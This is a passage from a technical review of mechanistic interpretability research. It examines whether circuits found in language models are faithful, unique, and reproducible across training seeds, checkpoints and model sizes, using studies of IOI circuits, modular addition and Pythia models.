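### Whether the intact model uses these circuits

Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves are all present and active when the model runs normally. But a search that trains masks can select any combination of edges that gives the right answer, including ones the intact model doesn't use. Setting the excluded edges to zero makes this more likely because it pushes activations far from their usual values.

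In the three-edge circuit, head 10.7 probably has to spread its attention evenly over the prompt because its query and key receive no input. In the intact model, the head has the same weights, but its query and key inputs allow it to attend selectively to particular tokens.

When the first of the two large IOI sheaves is removed from the model, accuracy falls to about 46%, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remain, along with most of the model's other edges. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both sheaves, or the second sheaf may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. In either case, the two sheaves are not independent routes to the answer that operate side by side.

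Research on other pruned models supports the same concern. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers train models with most weights set to zero, then prune them to isolate the part responsible for a task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) tests this pruning method and reports that it achieved a low loss even on a nonsense task. Pruning could also remove important attention patterns and change the roles of components. These results concern sparse models and a different pruning method, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how often it affects DiscoGP.

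A model's weights may contain connections that it doesn't normally use. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, describes interference weights, which can strongly connect two components that never interact on the data the model processes. A mask that changes which components are active could make the model use such a connection.

A related problem occurs when researchers replace parts of a model with a trained approximation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The approximation could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, which still matched the model's behaviour but not the way the model produced it.

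The objection does not explain all of the variation. Edge Pruning also found circuits with little overlap when removed edges carried corrupted values instead of zeros, so zero ablation is not the only cause. ACDC does not train masks, and its circuits still changed with the order of the search, although much less. GPT-2 small clearly contains several subgraphs that can perform IOI under these tests, but it is uncertain how many of them contribute to the model's answers when nothing is removed.

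### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads, called backup heads, took over the copying. Chen and colleagues describe a similar response, the Hydra effect, in which another component compensates for the loss of an important attention head or layer. McGrath and colleagues named the effect in 2023.

Coexisting circuits all contribute to the output during a normal run, while a backup head contributes little until the main head is ablated. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4. If two coexisting circuits each contribute 2, removing one leaves 2. In a model with a backup, the main head might contribute 4 and the backup almost nothing, but removing the main head might raise the backup's contribution to 3.5. The model still gives the right answer in both cases.

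Chen and colleagues say that their sheaves are not backups because they are already active in the intact model. But they test each sheaf with the rest of the model switched off, when backup heads are likely to take over. A sheaf could therefore contain backup heads and still perform perfectly. To tell whether it does, researchers would need to measure how much each sheaf contributes in the intact model, and whether this contribution changes when they remove the other sheaf.

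### Small groups of neurons

Researchers sometimes claim only that changing a particular group of neurons changes the model's answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much of such a group is necessary. A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted the study. Removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

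Yavuz tested three smaller models on questions that require two facts. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate name, such as "Simba". An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the intermediate name above the final answer. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

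| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped each answer | Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The selected group flipped the answers to 28 questions, and for 17 of them, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could flip the answer alone. The full group was therefore rarely needed to change an answer.

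These alternatives depend partly on the logit difference between the model's original answer and the competing one. Suppose each of 12 neurons can reduce this difference by 1. If the difference is 3.5, any four neurons will flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into three disjoint groups that each work. If it is 7.5, eight neurons are needed, and any two groups of eight must overlap, so there are no disjoint alternatives even though each neuron has the same effect.

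The measured effects followed a similar pattern. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures are only suggestive. Yavuz identified the subsets from logit differences, without checking the text the model would write. The subsets are not separate circuits, because the rest of the model kept running and could supply everything else needed for the answer.

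Another experiment shows why random neurons are too weak a comparison. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so the model relied on their usual level but apparently didn't use them to identify a particular capital.

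The neurons for the *Lion King* question and the other two-fact questions were more specific. These groups had much weaker effects on other questions when Yavuz used activations from the matching simpler question. However, activations from an unrelated two-fact question also reduced the preference for the right answer, typically by 85 to 92%. Part of the switch from "Scar" to "Simba" therefore comes from disrupting "Scar", whether or not the new activations contain information about "Simba".

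## Models trained from different seeds

Retraining a model from a new seed gives it different weights, so its circuits could differ from the original's even if the discovery method were perfectly consistent. In a 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that separately trained networks come to contain similar features and circuits. If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one (quoted in Trott, 2025, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*).

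The strong version of the hypothesis says that retraining reproduces the same circuits, while the weak version says that each network contains some members of a common family of circuits and the seed determines which. Bali and colleagues consider it unresolved which version is correct.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

The clearest tests use small networks whose learned algorithms researchers can work out from the weights and activations. The usual task is modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer does this by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm and describe a second one, the pizza algorithm.

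Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. For addition modulo *p*, the network represents the number *a* as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ and the frequency *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. On an ordinary clock, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, the same direction as 30°, which is the position of 1. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other, which attention can do.

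The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint's angle is either half the sum of the two points' angles or directly opposite that, and doubling it gives the right answer in both cases.

| Sum modulo 12 | Midpoint's distance from centre | Midpoint's direction | Direction doubled | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 0.97 | 195° | 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 3 | 0.26 | 15° | 30° | 1 |
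| 7 + 1 | 0 | none | none | should be 8 |

Averaging needs no multiplication. A network can double the angle using the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$, because simple neurons can easily compute absolute values. But the midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle is the centre, which has no direction.

The two algorithms therefore give a candidate answer *c* different scores:

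$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the network less confident when the two inputs are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this contrast in two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other's attention was fixed to weight every position equally. They measured how much the right answer's score depended on the difference between the inputs, on a scale where 0 means the difference explains all the variation. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, compared with 75% for the clock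 formula.

That network had three main circles, with frequencies of 17, 3 and 44, and where one was weak, others could compensate. For two numbers that differ by 26, the extra factor is 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. The network was right on 32.8% of inputs with one circle and 91.4% with three. A single network can run several copies of an algorithm in parallel.

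However, these networks differ in architecture as well as in seed. Zhong and colleagues also trained many transformers whose attention lay between fixed and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. The boundary depended on the strength of attention and the width of the network. Each run had a randomly chosen attention strength, so these experiments are better evidence about the effect of architecture than about that of the seed alone.

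Some networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy met a strict criterion for representing numbers as circles, and for transformers with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others had representations such as lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The low percentages give reason to doubt that it is universal, although they pool networks with very different settings.

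### A revised account of the two networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm after all. They looked at groups of hidden neurons with the same frequency instead of at individual neurons. Before its nonlinearity, each of these neurons approximately computes

$$N(a,b)=\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R),$$

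where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are phases that training sets for that neuron. If the two phases are equal, the formula becomes

$$N(a,b)=(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

The neurons' values then depend on only two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two points, however many neurons are in the group. These values form a flat disc, called the pizza representation. If the phases are independent, the values depend on four quantities, which trace out a torus, a ring-shaped surface with one angle for each input. Both representations differ from the one in the clock account, where the angles have already been added.

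Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on hundreds of networks trained from different initial weights. For each neuron, they recorded which pair of inputs activated it most strongly. In networks with ordinary attention and in those with fixed attention, these were mostly pairs of nearly equal numbers, as expected if the phases are equal. The distributions for the two kinds of network were very similar, though still statistically distinguishable. They also examined a clock model and a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

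This is strong evidence that the hidden neurons of the two networks receive the same kind of input. The evidence about the output scores is less clear. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues expect the dependence on the difference between the inputs to carry through to the output, but when Zhong and colleagues restricted the clock network to a single circle, its accuracy did not vary with that difference. The two networks may therefore start the calculation in the same way but finish it differently.

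*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks more abstractly, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In a network that adds modulo 59, the neurons with frequency 15 respond in a pattern that repeats about every 3.93 steps (59/15). These neurons narrow the answer to numbers roughly four apart, and groups of neurons with other frequencies narrow it further.

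By this description, two networks with different frequencies use the same algorithm with different numbers. This supports the weak version of universality but not the strong one. Universality also depends on how broadly researchers define the family. A network that receives its two inputs side by side, rather than added together, learns a torus instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality because a disc is a flattened torus, and they suggest that networks learn "either a universal manifold, or linear projections of it". More networks fit a family this broad, but researchers learn less about a new network's circuits from knowing that it belongs.

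Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements in which every step can be undone. Doing one shuffle of a deck of cards after another is also a group operation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda built on the clock account in 2023 and claimed that the algorithm generalises to all groups. If the clock account is wrong for modular addition, this claim needs to be re-examined too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not test any other group operation, so their results don't show what networks learn for those.

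### Ways in which two circuits can correspond

Researchers cannot yet read a language model's algorithms in the same detail, so they need other ways to compare circuits. Trott proposes five ways that circuits in separate models might correspond. His main example is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

| Respect | Two circuits correspond if they | Induction circuits in different models |
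|---|---|---|
| Function | do the same job | copy what followed an earlier occurrence |
| Timing | form at a similar point in training | follow similar courses during training |
| Position | are in similar layers | tend to have similar relative depths |
| Relations | have parts connected in a similar way | join a previous-token head to an induction head |
| Configuration | occupy similar regions of weight space | not tested, as far as Trott knows |

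Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an article for a general audience, treats similar function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same. Two circuits meet it if, for instance, removing each one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. Agreement in the other respects makes it more convincing that the circuits are the same. Circuits may correspond in one respect and not in another, so researchers need to specify which kind of universality they are claiming.

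### Attention heads in 1,210 retrained models

Bali and colleagues measured how well attention heads correspond across training seeds. They trained small models in 24 configurations, 50 times each. The configurations covered every combination of two, four or eight layers, eight or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. They also trained GPT-2 small five times with each algorithm, for a total of 1,210 models with between 7 million and 124 million parameters. They trained the smaller models on 2 billion tokens of text and GPT-2 small on 9 billion.

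The researchers' stability score, averaged here over 100 prompts, is 1 when every other model has a head with the same attention pattern in the same layer. In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. Other architectures had a similar dip. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, scores rose slightly but the dip remained. Most heads still had their best match at about the same depth, although middle-layer heads more often had theirs in a neighbouring layer.

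The heads in the middle layers were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer, which makes the dip harder to interpret. Heads with common patterns are easier to match, so the outer layers may score high because their heads are less varied. The score does not correct for this.

The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The gap was slightly smaller with 16 heads per layer than with eight, but this could be because each head had twice as many candidates for its best match. The 12-layer models also had different training data and only five seeds, so the comparison among models with two, four and eight layers is better evidence about the effect of depth.

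Longer prompts gave much lower scores. Bali and colleagues tested prompts of five to 50 words and attribute the decline to greater variation in how tokens interact. Part of the decline is probably arithmetic, because the first token can attend only to itself and so has the same attention pattern in every head. If one head makes every token attend to itself and another makes every token except the first attend to the one before, their patterns match only at the first token. Their cosine similarity is then 1/*n* for a prompt of *n* tokens, which is 0.20 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50.

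AdamW, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, made attention heads more stable than Adam did. The improvement was clear in all the models without MLP blocks and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them, but small in shallower models with MLP blocks. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. The training algorithm was the only planned difference between the paired models, so this is good evidence that it affects head stability.

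Bali and colleagues suggest that AdamW makes heads more stable by limiting the growth of weights. Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer models. They also report correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for two-layer models, but any two points give a perfect correlation. Another possibility is that smaller query weights spread a head's attention more evenly. Evenly spread patterns resemble each other, so the stability score could rise without the heads doing more similar jobs.

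Unstable heads could still be important. Bali and colleagues removed each head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, the heads that mattered more tended to be the less stable ones. They call the correlations within layers small and somewhat noisy, so the result only weakly supports their conclusion that the most critical components may be the hardest to reproduce.

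The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues compared it across models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar a model's activations are for every pair of prompts, then checks whether two models have the same pattern of similarities. CKA ignores rotations of the activations, which can differ between seeds without affecting what the model does. Bali and colleagues suggest that the stream's stability helps explain why retrained models behave alike although their heads differ. That is plausible, but a CKA score and a cosine similarity between attention patterns are on different scales, so the size of the difference between stream and heads means little. The stream also contains the input tokens' own vectors, which could make models look similar whatever their heads do.

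### When and where heads form in Pythia-14M

Pythia-14M has six layers of four attention heads each. Its developers released nine versions trained from different seeds, with checkpoints saved throughout training. Rivière and Trott (2025) used them in *Start Making Sense(s)* to study how the model interprets ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which means a food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They calculated the distance between the model's internal vectors for the same word in two sentences and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. They also measured how much each head attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settled its meaning.

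In the main released version, head 3.2 (head 2 in layer 3) attended most to the deciding word. Attention from this head and head 3.1 increased at about the same time as the model's performance. The researchers then disabled one or both heads by setting their query and key weights to zero. As a share of its normal score, the model's performance fell about 21 percentage points more than when they disabled other heads in the same layer, so the two heads do affect how the model represents ambiguous words. However, the model was never good at the task and explained only 15% of the variance in human ratings.

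Across the nine seeds, performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints, and the largest changes in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, after about 2 to 4 billion tokens. But the head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3 in roughly half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott take this as a sign that different mechanisms may support the same ability, even in models with the same architecture and training data.

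A difference of one layer is weak evidence that two seeds use different mechanisms, and attention scores alone cannot show whether they do. In the original sentences, the deciding word always came immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would score highly whatever the words meant. The researchers checked for this in the main version by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3.1 still attended to "friendly", but head 3.2 attended mainly to "of". On the nine seeds, they repeated the attention measurements with the original sentences only and did not disable any heads. The top head in one seed could therefore resemble head 3.1 while the top head in another resembles head 3.2.

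In Trott's study, previous-token heads also tended to be in layer 3 or layer 4 of Pythia-14M, depending on the seed, and to form around step 1,000, so the two studies may partly be measuring the same heads. Across seeds of the same model size, the growth of previous-token attention had an average correlation of 0.99. Curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same step will always correlate strongly, so this correlation confirms that the timing is similar across seeds but isn't evidence about what the heads do.

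### The same algorithm or a different one

Two models can use the same algorithm in different heads. For example, one model might use head 3.2 to detect the repeated name in an IOI prompt, while another uses head 4.1, and both might then copy the other name. Diagrams of their circuits would show different heads, but both models could be described as detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. A third model might choose a name by its position in the sentence, and researchers would notice the difference only if they tested both name orders.

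Separating these cases requires a measurement whose result would differ between the algorithms. Studies of modular addition have several. For instance, a network that uses the pizza algorithm should be less confident when its two input numbers are on opposite sides of a circle. Even so, researchers who examined the same trained models disagreed about whether the models contained one algorithm or two. Researchers also checked some steps only indirectly. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP block's outputs for every input, which confirmed that the block doubles the angle, but did not explain how its neurons do this.

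The studies of language models do not have such a measurement for each seed. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns, which do not record what a head copies. A head with no match is also ambiguous, because the retrained model might divide the same job between two heads. Their ablations measured how important a head was for predicting text in general, not what it contributed. The Pythia-14M study ran the tests that could reveal a head's function only on the main version. Both studies therefore show that retraining changes which heads have a given attention pattern and where they are, but not whether it changes the algorithm.

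### Evidence on whole circuits in large models

These studies of language models examined single heads and the residual stream. None extracted a complete task circuit, such as the one for IOI, from each retrained model and compared the circuits. A circuit also depends on the connections between heads, so it could change from one model to another even if every head had a close match, or keep its overall structure while its heads moved to other layers.

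The models are also small. The largest with several seeds in these studies is Pythia-410M, and Trott examined only its previous-token heads. Language models in general use have billions of parameters or more, and Trott notes that researchers have no alternative seeds for most models. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether whole circuits are universal at that size. The dip in the middle layers and its growth with depth are reasons not to assume that a circuit will reappear when a model is retrained, but extrapolating from an eight-layer model to a much deeper one is speculative.

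Reports of stability across seeds can also be misleading. Punzo and colleagues ran three searches for animacy circuits in each model and described them as having different "initializations", but all three used the same pretrained weights. The high overlap they found therefore does not show whether another training run of Llama or Gemma would have produced the same circuit.

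## Models of different sizes and stages of training

Most circuit studies examine one finished model, often a small one. Their results are more useful if the same circuit remains after further training and also appears in larger models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of circuits across training stages and model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.

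### Circuits at 154 checkpoints

The Pythia models suit this question because their developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training on 300 billion tokens. The checkpoints are close together at the start, then 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart. Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured only task performance in the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models, because searching for circuits would have taken too much compute.

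They used IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and a pronoun task, in which a sentence about Paul should continue with "he" rather than "she". The datasets were small, with 70 prompts each for IOI and pronouns and 200 each for the other two. At every checkpoint, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit, with at most 5% of the edges, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

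All the models except the smallest tended to reach the same final performance, and they learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the same rate as Pythia-160m.

The attention heads that support IOI and Greater-Than also appeared at similar points in models of different sizes.

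| Type of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | predicts the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | at about the same time |
| Name mover | copies the right name to the output | between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression | lowers the score of an earlier token that the model already strongly predicts | in the same period, at varying speeds |

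Performance on Greater-Than rose immediately after the induction heads formed, and performance on IOI rose as the name mover heads formed or just after. Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are responsible for the improvement. Patching confirmed that the circuits use these types of head. The timing alone would be weak evidence, since other parts of the model may form in the same period. All the Pythia models learned from the same dataset, which may be why the timing barely depends on size. A model trained on different text could learn the same tasks earlier or later.

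### Heads that lose their roles

A model can keep a type of head during training while the particular heads of that type change. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to show more of it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

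Search noise is unlikely to explain these changes, because Tigges and colleagues identified name movers and successor heads with a score that doesn't depend on which edges a search selects. They calculated what each head's weights would write to the output if the head attended to a given token. They suggest that the model may repair itself when a head changes, much as backup heads take over after an ablation, but they did not test this.

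### Testing whether the algorithm stays the same

Because the heads change, Tigges and colleagues describe the IOI algorithm by the types of head involved and the order in which they pass on information. In Pythia-160m at the end of training, the algorithm resembles GPT-2 small's. Induction heads detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads ("S" for the sentence's subject, John) use this information to steer the name movers away from that name. Copy suppression heads also help by lowering the score of "John", whereas in GPT-2 small, heads of this type lower the score of the right answer.

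To check whether a model still used this algorithm at other checkpoints, they used path patching, which changes one head's output but lets the change reach the answer only through chosen receiving components. For each step they calculated

$$R=\frac{\sum_{h\in T}|E_h|}{\sum_{h\in H}|E_h|}$$

where $E_h$ is the effect of patching head *h*, *H* contains all the heads that could affect the receivers, and *T* contains those of the expected type. For the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, *T* contains the S-inhibition heads and the receivers are the name movers. If the S-inhibition heads account for 3 units of a total effect of 4, the ratio is 75%. The researchers classified the heads again at each checkpoint, so one head could replace another without lowering the ratio.

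They calculated these ratios for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, starting from the point in training when all the types of head had appeared. The ratios were generally above 50%, and the ratio for the heads that write directly to the output was above 70%. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The larger models used much the same algorithm, but they also had duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Pythia-160m's circuit had no heads of this type.

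This is good evidence that the same types of head remain important for IOI, but the test could miss some changes in the algorithm. It counts name movers and copy suppression heads together, although they reach the answer differently. A model that stopped copying "Mary" and relied on suppressing "John" would no longer need the S-inhibition heads, because only the name movers use their output. The first ratio could still be 80%, and the other two could stay the same because they measure shares of the effect on particular receivers, not how much those receivers affect the answer.

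The criterion for the earliest step is also lenient. A head counted as an induction or duplicate-token head if it scored above average on either behaviour, although the researchers also inspected the attention patterns. If a third of heads were above average on each score and the two scores were unrelated, 56% of all heads would qualify, so a ratio slightly above 50% would be no better than chance. Calculating the ratio for randomly chosen heads would give a baseline.

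Bayat Makou and colleagues object that the study compares circuits at the level of heads and doesn't test whether the structural changes affect function. A transfer test between checkpoints could address this, since a head label refers to the same head throughout a training run.

### How the circuits change and grow

Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each circuit's components overlapped with those at earlier checkpoints, giving recent checkpoints more weight. Larger models tended to have higher overlap and fewer sudden drops, while Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m were the most volatile. Circuits gradually became more like their final versions, though components kept entering and leaving. The pronoun circuit could change considerably even late in training.

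The similarity score rose more smoothly when edges were weighted, which suggests that much of the turnover involves components near the cut-off. Some of it may come from the search, since a small change in the model's weights can move a borderline edge into or out of the circuit. Repeating the search with new prompts at a single checkpoint would show how much turnover to expect when the model hasn't changed.

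Larger models had circuits with more components. The correlation between the number of parameters and average circuit size was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the Greater-Than correlation does. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models could not yet do the tasks, so the circuits from those checkpoints mean little.

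Parameter count is an imperfect measure of how large a model's circuits can be. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, with 144 components compared with 408. Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth in circuit size to larger models spreading the same role over more heads.

### Why overlap between searches falls

Two later studies found that repeated searches agree less in larger models. Méloux and colleagues report a "notable degradation in stability" from GPT-2 small to the Llama models. On their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the mean Jaccard index fell from 0.795 in Pythia-70m to 0.385 in Pythia-1.4b.

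The GPT-2 and Llama comparison is weak evidence about size, because the models come from different families. The result also depends on how the researchers varied the data. On IOI, GPT-2 small's circuits were much more stable than Llama-3.2-1B's with bootstrap datasets, but only marginally more stable with new datasets or paraphrased prompts. The instruction-tuned Llama model's circuits were less stable than GPT-2 small's in all three conditions.

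The Pythia comparison is more informative and includes a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement. The table gives the average number of edges in its circuits and the index between circuits found using separate samples of the same kind of prompt. The share of edges kept and the chance level follow from the reported sizes.

| Model | Edges in graph | Edges in circuit | Share kept | Chance level | Jaccard index |
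|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30 | 2.3% | 0.011 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 99 | 0.9% | 0.004 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 133 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 151 | 1.5% | 0.008 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 386 | 0.5% | 0.002 | 0.59 |

On the copying task, Pythia-1.4b's circuits are sparser than Pythia-70m's, so they overlap less by chance (about 0.014, compared with 0.18). This difference explains little of the decline in the index, which still falls steeply after correction for chance. On the agreement task, the index falls from 0.91 to 0.59 even though chance overlap is negligible in every model.

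A larger graph may make circuits less stable, because more edges give a search more candidates near its cut-off. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m but only an eighth as many edges, and its circuits were more stable on both tasks. This suggests that graph size matters. It can't be the only cause, though, because Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have graphs of exactly the same size, and the larger model's circuits were less stable on both tasks. Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b have graphs of nearly the same size, and the larger model's circuits were less stable on copying but more stable on agreement.

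Some of the difference in stability could come from stricter pruning of the larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the pruning threshold separately for each model, and on the copying task it was about 2.5 times as high for the larger model in both of the pairs with similar graphs. The larger models' circuits were also less faithful, with a KL divergence of about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the smaller models.

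Noisier scores might partly explain why circuits are less stable in larger models. An edge's importance might vary more between prompts in a larger model, but Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small, so their study has no direct evidence of this. Gradient-based estimates of importance may also become less reliable as models grow. To recover half the model's accuracy on the copying task, EAP-IG, which uses gradients, needed a circuit 1.5 times the size of ACDC's in Pythia-70m and five times the size in Pythia-1.4b. Less reliable estimates could have contributed to the instability in Llama, where the researchers used EAP-IG. They don't explain the decline in the Pythia circuits, which came from ACDC, a method that doesn't use gradients.

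Larger models may have more redundant ways to produce the same answer, in which case small differences between samples can determine which one the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues favour this explanation. They found that the edges common to the circuits from all five input conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. In the four larger models, including edges found in at least three conditions restored nearly all of the missing accuracy.

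Noise could produce the same pattern. If each search has a 95% chance of finding a useful edge, that edge will appear in all five circuits only 77% of the time, but in at least three 99.9% of the time. Keeping only the edges found in all five would then remove nearly a quarter of the useful ones, which could be enough to break the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with several independent pathways in the model but do not confirm them, which would require targeted ablations of multiple circuits.

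Shuffling the order in which ACDC tests edges, while keeping the prompts fixed, would help separate redundancy from sampling noise. Chen and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, and repeating it across the Pythia models would show whether the effect of order grows with model size.

Differences in the models' accuracy on the task are another possible cause. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is probably the main reason their measures vary between models, since Pythia-70m is right on only 30 to 67% of copying prompts. But the other four models are all at least 92.9% accurate, and their overlap still falls from 0.589 to 0.385.

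### Steadier components, less repeatable edges

Greater stability over training is compatible with lower overlap between searches. Tigges and colleagues compared components as a model's weights changed, while Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edges found with different prompts in a model with fixed weights. A larger model could keep the same heads throughout training and still have many interchangeable connections between them at every checkpoint. For example, the two sheaves that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small shared most of their nodes but few of their edges.

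Larger models could also look steadier over training because their circuits have more components. If two of 20 components are replaced, the Jaccard index is 0.82, but if two of 100 are replaced, it is 0.96. A larger model's weights may also change less between checkpoints. Neither effect would make the edges more repeatable when the prompts change.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

Pythia-2.8b is the largest model from which any of these three studies extracted circuits. The repeated searches that measured edge overlap covered models only up to 1.4 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and also go through post-training, which Tigges and colleagues did not examine.

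The decline in overlap is too poorly understood to extrapolate. It could continue in models with more layers and heads if it depends mainly on the size of the graph, but better scoring or a different pruning threshold might reduce it. The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from only one task in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Finding name movers in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence of how a frontier model solves a problem that those models cannot.

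## Methods for finding and reporting reproducible circuits

A single search returns a list of edges but doesn't show which of them another search would also find. More accurate scoring, such as conductance-based EAP, removes some of the noise before the search selects edges. Other methods leave the scoring unchanged, repeat the selection, and keep the edges that are selected often enough.

### Keeping the edges that most runs find

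Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, input→A→B→output and input→C→output. Five extraction runs on different samples of prompts return slightly different circuits.

| Edges | Runs that found them | In the intersection | In the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| input→A, B→output | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | yes |
| A→B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | yes |
| input→C, C→output | 1, 3, 4 | no | yes |
| A→D, D→B | 5 | no | no |
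| input→E, E→output | 2 | no | no |

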